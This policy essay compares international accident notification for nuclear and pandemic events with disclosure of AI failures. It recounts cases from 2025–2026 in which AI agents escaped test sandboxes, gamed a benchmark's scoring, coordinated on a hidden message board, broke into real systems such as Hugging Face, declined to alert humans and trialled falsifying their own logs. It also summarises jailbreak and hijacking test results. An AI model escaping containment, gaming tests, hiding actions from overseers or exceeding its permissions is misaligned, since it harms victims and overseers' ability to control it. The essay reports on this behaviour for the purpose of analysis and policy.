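On September 26, 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states meeting in Vienna adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that the treaty took effect on October 27. It took effect so quickly partly because only three states had to accept it.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law) requires a state to notify only if several conditions all hold.

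- The accident involves a listed civilian or military facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel. The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", but not nuclear weapons.
- Radioactive material escapes or is likely to.
- The material has crossed a border or may do so.
- The release could matter for radiological safety in another country.

When these conditions hold, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that the release may affect, giving the nature, time and location of the accident. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows about the accident's cause and likely course, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken or planned. It must add to this information as the emergency develops and, as far as practicable, answer questions from affected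 countries. Each state must keep a contact point available at all times. A state that reports in confidence can restrict how others use the details.

The treaty does not require a country to report an accident that harms only its own citizens, even if other countries could learn a lot from it. A separate article lets states report accidents with nuclear weapons voluntarily. The treaty gives no figure for how much radiation is significant, and it does not provide for inspections or penalties. States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they may opt out of that procedure when they join.

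Compliance has been uneven. When a tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan informed the IAEA the same day. But the accident was already publicly visible, and in April South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, but unlike in 1986, no state admitted a release. France's nuclear safety institute concluded that the source probably lay between the Volga and the Urals. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a Russian plant that processes spent nuclear fuel, but Russia's state nuclear company denied there had been an accident. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to threaten health, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that the treaty did not require it to notify anyone.

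### Covid-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) office in China learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. The first full genome of the virus became public on January 11, 2020. Laboratories may have had partial and possibly complete sequences earlier, according to the *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) by SAGO, a WHO expert advisory group.

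China and the United States accused each other before anyone had investigated where the virus came from. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. On April 30 President Trump said he had seen evidence that it came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading center of coronavirus research, but declined to describe the evidence.

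Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, had called for an independent international inquiry on April 19. A week later the Chinese ambassador suggested in a newspaper interview that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and imposed tariffs of about 80 percent on Australian barley, and it later took measures against wine and other goods. Beijing gave technical reasons for each, and it had opened the barley case in 2018. But the ambassador's warning and the number of products affected make it hard to believe that Payne's call for an inquiry played no part. China lifted the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine tariffs in 2024.

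Also in May 2020, WHO's member states passed a resolution calling for work to identify the source of the virus. China supported it. The resolution named no country and had far more sponsors than Australia's proposal, so Beijing could accept it without seeming to give way to a rival's ally.

Foreign experts visited Wuhan in early 2021 under terms that WHO and China had agreed. Their joint report with Chinese scientists called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely". As Fortune (2021) reported, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the assessment was not extensive enough and asked for fuller data. The United States, Japan, Britain and ten other countries jointly criticised the report. In July 2021 China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

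In June 2025 SAGO reported that it still lacked much of the information it needed to assess the possibility of a laboratory accident. WHO had repeatedly asked China for the health records of laboratory staff and for documents on safety practices in Wuhan. Tedros added that China had not provided hundreds of viral sequences from early patients or more detailed information on animals sold in the city's markets, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. China cooperated in part. Its scientists gave presentations to SAGO and published tests of 43,850 blood samples taken in Wuhan before 2020, none of which contained antibodies specific to the virus. But SAGO did not have the original raw data from any source.

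SAGO concluded that the available evidence best supports a natural jump from animals to people, but it could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident and left the question of origin open.

China's National Health Commission replied that the country had shared its data. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, carried the commission's statement that "certain countries and individuals" had manipulated the report and that some of the demands on China were groundless. Other governments also withheld information. WHO had asked Germany and the United States for material too, and Tedros said that neither WHO nor SAGO had seen other governments' intelligence reports on the origin or the data behind them. When a government accuses a rival on secret evidence, outsiders cannot check the charge and the rival has an easy reason to dismiss it.

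Three SAGO members, including those from China and Russia, asked not to be listed as authors. A fourth made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication.

### Which came first, accusation or secrecy?

The secrecy at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl began before foreign governments asked about the accidents. Local authorities were warning people about meat in April 1979, 11 months before American diplomats raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and Moscow had kept quiet about Chernobyl for two days before Sweden asked. In Wuhan, any delay in releasing the virus's genome also came before foreign governments began to allege a laboratory leak.

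Accusations may still make secrecy last longer, because a government that has denied a charge can't later disclose the accident without also admitting that it lied. Internal Soviet papers in Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) give an example. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording within a day.

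Moscow probably hid the accident more to protect its illegal program than to stay consistent with its earlier denials. It had hidden the program since the 1970s, and would have had reason to hide the accident even if Washington had never mentioned it.

Private pressure backed by good evidence achieved more than the public campaign had. Vladimir Pasechnik, a leading Soviet weapons scientist, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the program. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors quietly presented a joint protest in Moscow, and the next day the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Gorbachev a memo about the program. Long negotiations led to the first British and American visits to the weapons complex in January 1991. Soviet officials lied throughout, however, and the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. Only a new government, which had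 less to lose from the truth, admitted what had happened.

The effect of accusation is harder to judge for Covid-19. China admitted foreign experts in 2021 despite a year of American accusations, so they did not end cooperation at once. China refused the second phase two months after President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the origin. Anger at the accusations could explain the refusal, but so could an existing unwillingness to open the laboratories to anybody. China's treatment of Australia probably also showed other countries that asking for an inquiry could be expensive.

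These three cases cannot show how often accusation deepens secrecy. They are famous because a rival noticed and a dispute followed, so the sample excludes accidents that governments hid successfully or reported promptly and without controversy.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chernobyl's fallout reached other countries and carried evidence of its origin. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may also find traces, but they may not identify who was running the agent. A victim that notices nothing depends on the developer to disclose the intrusion. Australia's prime minister complained of a delay in such disclosure over the national healthcare database.

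Many other AI failures, such as a model deceiving its testers or evading monitoring during an internal trial, leave no trace outside the company for foreign instruments to detect. Sverdlovsk is the closer comparison here, since American analysts did not recognize the accident until emigrants began to talk. Rival governments would have to learn of such failures from employees, spies, outside evaluators or the developer itself. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since foreigners can test them after release.

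Detection also takes preparation. Some of Sweden's radiation stations registered a rise on April 27, 1986, but the alarm came only the next day, at the Forsmark nuclear plant. Sweden identified the source as a reactor accident using air samplers it had set up to check compliance with nuclear test bans. AI has no comparable network that states built for another purpose and could also use to detect accidents.

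A nuclear notification also reveals relatively little. A neighboring country can use a report of how much radioactive iodine is drifting toward it without learning how to build a better reactor. A report of an AI failure, however, often reveals a system's capabilities as well as its dangers. The Soviet government faced an extreme form of this problem after Sverdlovsk, because it could not admit the leak without revealing a biological weapons program that violated an arms treaty. AI developers who report a failure are not admitting to a treaty violation, so their governments have one less reason to hide it.

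Another difference is that most leading AI developers are private companies. The Soviet state owned both Compound 19 and Chernobyl, and state bodies run the Wuhan laboratories that WHO asked about. Private ownership need not prevent a notification treaty from working, since the 1986 convention covers accidents at facilities run by any person or company under a state's jurisdiction. But the incident channel between the United States and China, like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, connects governments, which can pass on only what they know. A company that fears lawsuits or lost customers may not tell its own government in time.

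Private ownership could also make failures easier to admit. A government that reports a company's failure can blame the company and present itself as the regulator, which Moscow could not do at Sverdlovsk. This advantage shrinks when the government treats the company as a national champion in a race, because the company's failure then embarrasses the government too.

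## Failures of Chinese models reported by American testers: DeepSeek and Kimi K3

Western governments learned of the Soviet accidents from emigrants, satellites and air samplers. The leading Chinese AI models are far easier to examine, because most of their developers let anyone download them. Two American tests attracted particular attention. In September 2025 a US government center reported weak safeguards in models from DeepSeek. In August 2026 an American security startup reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, had got out of a test environment. Many of the testers' findings hold up, but officials and news outlets drew conclusions that the tests could not support.

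### The DeepSeek evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The plan also directed it to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems.

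NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which came out on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. It reported three results on security and political content:

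- In hijacking tests, an agent working for a user comes across malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials, all in a simulated environment.
- In jailbreaking tests, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique. The American models responded to 8 percent.
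- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Other findings were about competition. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, and one American model cost 35 percent less for similar performance. CAISI said DeepSeek lagged in adoption too, though downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

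Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek a test of "American vs. adversary AI", said it was clear that "American AI dominates", and warned that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one Chinese company, but Lutnick's warning would also cover a French or South Korean model. In Hong Kong, the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the "adversary AI" label, and its headline also generalized from DeepSeek to Chinese models.

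The jailbreaking result is the most convincing, because CAISI gave the rates and they are very far apart. DeepSeek had also acknowledged, in a paper on R1 that Nature published two weeks earlier, that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate and said that a separate risk-control system raised it considerably. People who download the weights do not get that system. A test of the model alone is therefore a fair guide for a business that runs DeepSeek on its own servers, but a poor guide to the safety of DeepSeek's own app.

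The hijacking result is harder to interpret because CAISI's announcement gave only a ratio. "12 times more likely" could mean 60 percent against 5 percent or 1.2 percent against 0.1 percent, and a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its email needs to know which. The figure for political narratives is also only a ratio, and it doesn't measure a safety failure in the usual sense. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a model that repeats the party's line may be doing what its developer intended. A foreign newspaper or school could still have good reason to reject the model for this.

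CAISI also had a conflict of interest. It describes itself as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and it is the American industry's main point of contact for testing. Its mandate gave it a reason to make DeepSeek look bad. The report also mixed prices and market share with security findings, which made it easy to dismiss as advertising. These problems don't make the 94 percent figure wrong, and anyone who doubts it can download R1-0528 and try common jailbreaks on it.

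### A more sober assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI wrote very differently about a Chinese model in July 2026. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test measured how far the models got in turning known flaws into working attacks, using 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, whereas the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

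In another test, the models had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The average results were:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven of theirs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

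Moonshot's safeguards on Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting any of these attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on.

The joint study contained no triumphant quotation from a minister and no mention of adversaries. It described its results as preliminary and stated that its overall estimate for Kimi K3 was based on one benchmark. It came out four days before the promised release of the weights, giving companies a short warning of what attackers would soon be able to download. The British partner may have helped with the tone. AISI was already following the subject, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes an AISI analysis which found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in hacking ability during the year.

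### What Kimi K3 did in Frontier's test

Frontier Security, the American startup, was testing how well Kimi K3 could defend computer systems. It built its sandbox with Inspect, a free toolkit that AISI publishes for AI testing. AISI took no part in the test, according to the Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026).

Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, quotes Frontier's post at length. The sandbox blocked most websites, but a gap in its settings left GitHub, a public site for sharing code, accessible. Kimi K3 examined its network connection, found the gap, downloaded the benchmark's public files and read the solution in them, all without breaking into anything. Frontier called this "specification gaming", meaning achieving the goal that a test measures in a way the tester did not intend.

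Frontier and AISI disagreed about the gap. Frontier said that it had used Inspect's default settings, according to *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. It also said that it had not deliberately allowed internet access. AISI told Wired that Frontier's claims were "inaccurate and irresponsible", according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). AISI said that users were responsible for configuring the software and that it had published detailed guidance. It told Bloomberg that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims. Both may have a point, because defaults that leave a route to the internet are risky for careless users, but a company that needs an isolated sandbox should check that it has one.

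Whichever of them was at fault, Moonshot had neither built nor run the sandbox. The test therefore shows only how Kimi K3 behaved when it found an opening, not how well Moonshot contains its own agents.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, thought this behavior set Kimi K3 apart, saying the model lacked the internal guardrails of other leading models, which made it "a very good hacking model". But Frontier gave evidence about only one model. To show that Kimi K3 was less restrained than its American rivals, it would have had to test them in the same leaky sandbox. Other evidence suggests that the weakness is common. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 percent of tests. Frontier itself wrote that if a network path to the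 solution exists, "a sufficiently capable agent will find it".

Reading an answer key is also weak evidence that a model would help a criminal. The joint British and American study tested this more directly and supports half of Singer's remark. Kimi K3 attempted attacks when asked, but it was much worse at them than the best American models.

### How a startup's test became a British government facility

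Frontier's announcement reached the press between August 5 and August 7, and the description of the sandbox changed as the story spread. The Reuters report in Business Standard, *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, said Kimi K3 had escaped an environment "developed by" the UK institute, which was roughly right because the institute had developed the software. Bloomberg's first version, published in The Straits Times as *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), described a sandbox "from" the institute, and the newspaper's AI-generated summary called it a "British government cyber-testing sandbox".

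Other accounts went further. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that the institute had "operated" the environment (Avcioglu, *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, 2026). An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), placed the tests "in the UK". RANE, a company that sells analysis of political risk, wrote in *china moonshot ai escapes sandbox during testing* (2026) that the misconfiguration was in the institute's software, which was the point in dispute.

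These changes moved responsibility away from Frontier, which had set up the test, and toward the British government and the Chinese model. They also made the event seem more like a diplomatic matter. If a Chinese system had broken out of a British government facility, Britain might have had to raise it with China, whereas an American startup's poorly contained test would hardly concern either government.

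Haste probably explains the errors better than malice. The Straits Times published before AISI had answered Bloomberg's questions, and the later version in Insurance Journal stated that Frontier had run the test alone with free software. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported the test correctly on August 7. Its *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) described a sandbox "built on" the institute's software and said in the headline that the model had not needed to hack anything.

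Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) made a subtler mistake when it named Moonshot alongside Meta as a lab whose agents had broken out of containment. Meta's agent had escaped during a test for Meta, but Kimi K3 was running in an outside party's sandbox, and Moonshot may have learned of the episode when the public did.

### Reactions to Chinese and American failures

The American models' failures attracted more attention than Kimi K3's, and deserved to, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into the systems of real organizations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told colleagues to remember OpenAI's break-in as "the first true AI safety incident". On August 7, as the Kimi K3 story was spreading, OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking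 abilities.

The closest parallel among American models occurred in an evaluation that the British government did run, in which UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. UK AISI disclosed that in ten of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents did much more than Kimi K3, which only looked up an answer.

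The proposed remedies differed too. After the American incidents, government leaders called for stricter screening of models and more secure test environments. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* describes how the Kimi K3 case instead added to a debate in Washington about restricting open-weight models. The White House had already accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly asked the government to consider restricting open releases that involved unauthorized distillation. Such a rule could protect their property, but it would also remove some of their cheapest competitors. A commentator quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) took the American companies' lobbying as a sign that they saw open models as a serious threat.

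One safety argument for treating open models differently is that a developer can withdraw or repair a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Frontier pointed out that anyone could already run Kimi K3, whereas the American models in the summer's incidents were either unreleased or running with lowered safeguards. Yet the models most capable of hacking were the closed American ones, and a ban on Chinese weights would have prevented none of their break-ins.

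Countries that buy both American and Chinese AI have other interests. In July, before Frontier's test, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advised Britain not to copy any tighter American restrictions. It argued that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would fall hardest on British firms that could not afford the largest American labs' fees. It cited an estimate by the American investment firm a16z that about 80 percent of startups using open models depended on Chinese ones.

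Moonshot did not immediately comment to Bloomberg or Reuters. The story did circulate in China, where the QbitAI article appeared on Sina, a large news portal, on August 8. Its headline translates roughly as "Kimi K3 has lost control too: star student AI escapes the sandbox just to find the answers". 衡宇 reported Frontier's criticism, AISI's denial and Frontier's reply, and described Kimi K3 as the latest leading model to escape its restrictions, after those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The article's tone was amused, and it did not present the test as an American attack on China. It also reported that Frontier considered Kimi and other open-weight models useful for defending networks, which much of the English coverage left out.

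### Testing without consent

A tester who has downloaded a model's weights can repeat an experiment thousands of times, modify the model and publish the results without the developer knowing that any test took place. But Kimi K3's weights take up 1.5 terabytes, so mainly organizations with substantial computing infrastructure can run it, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

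Outsiders can also test a model through its developer's online service, but with more limits. CAISI and AISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Chinese researchers who want to examine the strongest American models always have to use the company's service, and the company can watch what they do or close their accounts. Even METR, which American companies invited in, had to let those companies redact its findings.

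As a result, outsiders will probably publish more failures of open-weight models, even if these models are no less safe than closed ones. This affects Chinese firms more than American ones. President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. To Beijing, it can look as though Chinese companies let the world inspect their models and Washington uses what it finds to argue for keeping them out. If tests regularly led to bans, Chinese developers would have a reason to stop releasing weights. Foreigners would then lose their best way to check the models.

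The same test can serve the public and be used as a trade weapon. A hospital about to connect a DeepSeek agent to its email in 2025 would have wanted to know about the hijacking results, whatever Lutnick hoped to gain from them. Frontier, a young company with an interest in publicity, gave laboratories in any country useful advice when it recommended blocking network access by default and checking what an agent did as well as its score. Which role a test plays depends mostly on what the publisher adds to the results. CAISI's two reports both placed American models ahead, but a Chinese engineer could read the one on Kimi K3 as a technical document, whereas Lutnick's statement invited Chinese readers to treat the DeepSeek report as an attack.

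Testers would be harder to accuse of a trade motive if they ran American open-weight models through the same tests, as CAISI did with gpt-oss in 2025, and gave the developer the results before publication. Advance notice would have little downside when the problem is a missing safeguard, because the developer can't repair copies already downloaded but can improve its next model and warn its users.

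### What Chinese developers disclose themselves

Chinese developers sometimes publish their own failures. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper released by a team at Alibaba at the end of 2025, describes an incident during the training of an agent called ROME. The company's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary security problem, then traced the activity to the agent. Without being asked, it had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency.

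In that case, an agent overstepped its limits inside a Chinese company, a kind of failure that foreigners cannot discover by downloading weights. The researchers reported it months before the American disclosures of summer 2026 and admitted that the behavior went beyond the intended sandbox. DeepSeek also disclosed that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks, but outsiders could have found that weakness themselves.

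Both admissions appeared in research papers that mainly described how the developers had built a capable model. Such papers reach other engineers, often months after the event, and the authors choose which failures to include. They do not serve as prompt warnings to victims or regulators. Anthropic's system cards have some of the same limits, but Anthropic and OpenAI also issued separate public statements about their agents' break-ins.

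Rivalry with the United States is only one possible reason for a Chinese company to keep quiet about its model's failures. After Kimi K3's launch, Moonshot was on track for a funding round that would value it at $50 billion. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, cites a Bloomberg report that the company had also told investors it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months. A company in that position has good commercial reasons not to discuss a model that cheats on tests, whichever country the testers come from.

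## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and China's response

Two weeks before the Kimi K3 story broke, OpenAI admitted to a much more serious failure. Agents it was testing had escaped from their sandbox and broken into the American platform Hugging Face without any human telling them to. Over the next five weeks, OpenAI published a good deal about how this had happened, including some of its own mistakes. The case is a useful test of what a leading American developer loses abroad by being open about a failure.

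### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real software flaws. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

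Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw involved could not be used in an attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck on these 198 looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave each other messages through a shared service that supplied them with software, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198.

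The fullest account of what followed comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments.

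OpenAI's first statement described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

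Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but joined it anyway. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. At least a fifth showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small, successful trials of this, but the investigators found no case of an agent using it to hide something larger.

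The agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They did little harm to Hugging Face's customers. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to have been connected with hacking benchmarks.

### From the first warning to the final report

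Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, agents begin leaving each other messages and later reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this in late May. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
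| July 5 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the software service. They shut it down and rebuild it. |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it. It does not know whose. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data. |
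| July 19 | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network starts an investigation. OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacts the company again. The two firms realize that they are investigating the same incident. |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff describe the message board, and its origins in May, at the Black Hat security conference. |
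| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs. |

OpenAI went public one day after it identified its own agents as the attackers. It made that identification nine days after the intrusion began and almost eight weeks after its staff first saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who led the response on July 5 did not understand that agents were communicating with each other, although colleagues had seen it in May and again on June 27. OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It was late because it had not understood what its agents were doing, and nothing in this sequence suggests that worry about China held up the announcement.

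By July 20 OpenAI also had little choice. Hugging Face had already published its notice and reported the attack to the police, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. They would probably have identified the culprit soon. OpenAI deserves credit for speed and for much of the later detail, but the case doesn't show that it would have announced a break-in that the victim had missed. (It did not announce a separate incident involving a German wiki.)

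The first statement also left a lot out. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but didn't mention the warnings from May, June or early July. On July 28 it added that the agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. Executives at other companies were pressing for more information, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on July 23. The next day, the company promised a technical report.

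Hugging Face released a long technical timeline in late July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how its agents got out. OpenAI did tell the maker of the faulty software about the flaws its agents had found. The maker listed eight in its release notes, so any company using the product, in China or elsewhere, could fix them.

### What the outside investigators could examine

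In late July METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and examine the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted investigators to find out how the behavior had arisen in training and whether the company's remedies would address the cause. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

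The work at OpenAI began on July 29 and was much narrower.

| What METR's proposal asked for | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The chance to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had locked that model away from its own researchers too. |
| Complete records of the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, which covered most of the relevant activity from July 7 to 13 |
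| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for causes | Nothing, because the causes in training lay outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agreement excluded the agents' behavior in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the alerts and its plans for improvement. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. To protect intellectual property, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had marked it.

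The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had six days on site, and some transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They could not rule out that Sol, one of the two models under investigation, had misled them. They also acknowledged that a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this concern had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

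OpenAI had planned to host the investigators for a single two-day visit. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts.

The sharpest criticism concerned the days after July 13, when agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considered this probably the most alarming event, and objected that nobody independent had investigated it. An OpenAI researcher replied that the cluster was separate from the computers with access to the models' weights. Patel accepted that, but thought it wrong that the public had to rely on such a reply. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its staff had written for the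 agents.

These gaps are serious because OpenAI had the most to lose on the excluded questions. A foreign government that wanted to know whether OpenAI could now contain its agents would learn little from the METR and Redwood report. But the investigation did improve the public record by establishing how many agents had taken part and correcting the widespread belief, which Platformer admitted it had repeated, that they had attacked to steal answers.

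### Other companies check their own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start reviewing its records on July 23 for similar cases. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It searched more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Three of its models had each compromised a real organization's systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

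The earliest of these cases dated from April. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes the most serious case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database of real records and continued even after recognizing that the system was real. An internal research model stopped once it recognized that its own target was real. Anthropic sent notices to the three organizations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything, and might never have found out without OpenAI's disclosure.

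Meta followed on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that the cases at Meta and Anthropic began with configuration errors that gave the models internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped through an unknown software flaw they had found. Meta promised a full account after its investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Irregular was also involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some of the apparent pattern across the American industry may therefore reflect how one contractor sets up tests.

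The UK AI Security Institute published its catalogue of 19 unsanctioned actions at about the same time. Five of the seven models it tested took no such actions.

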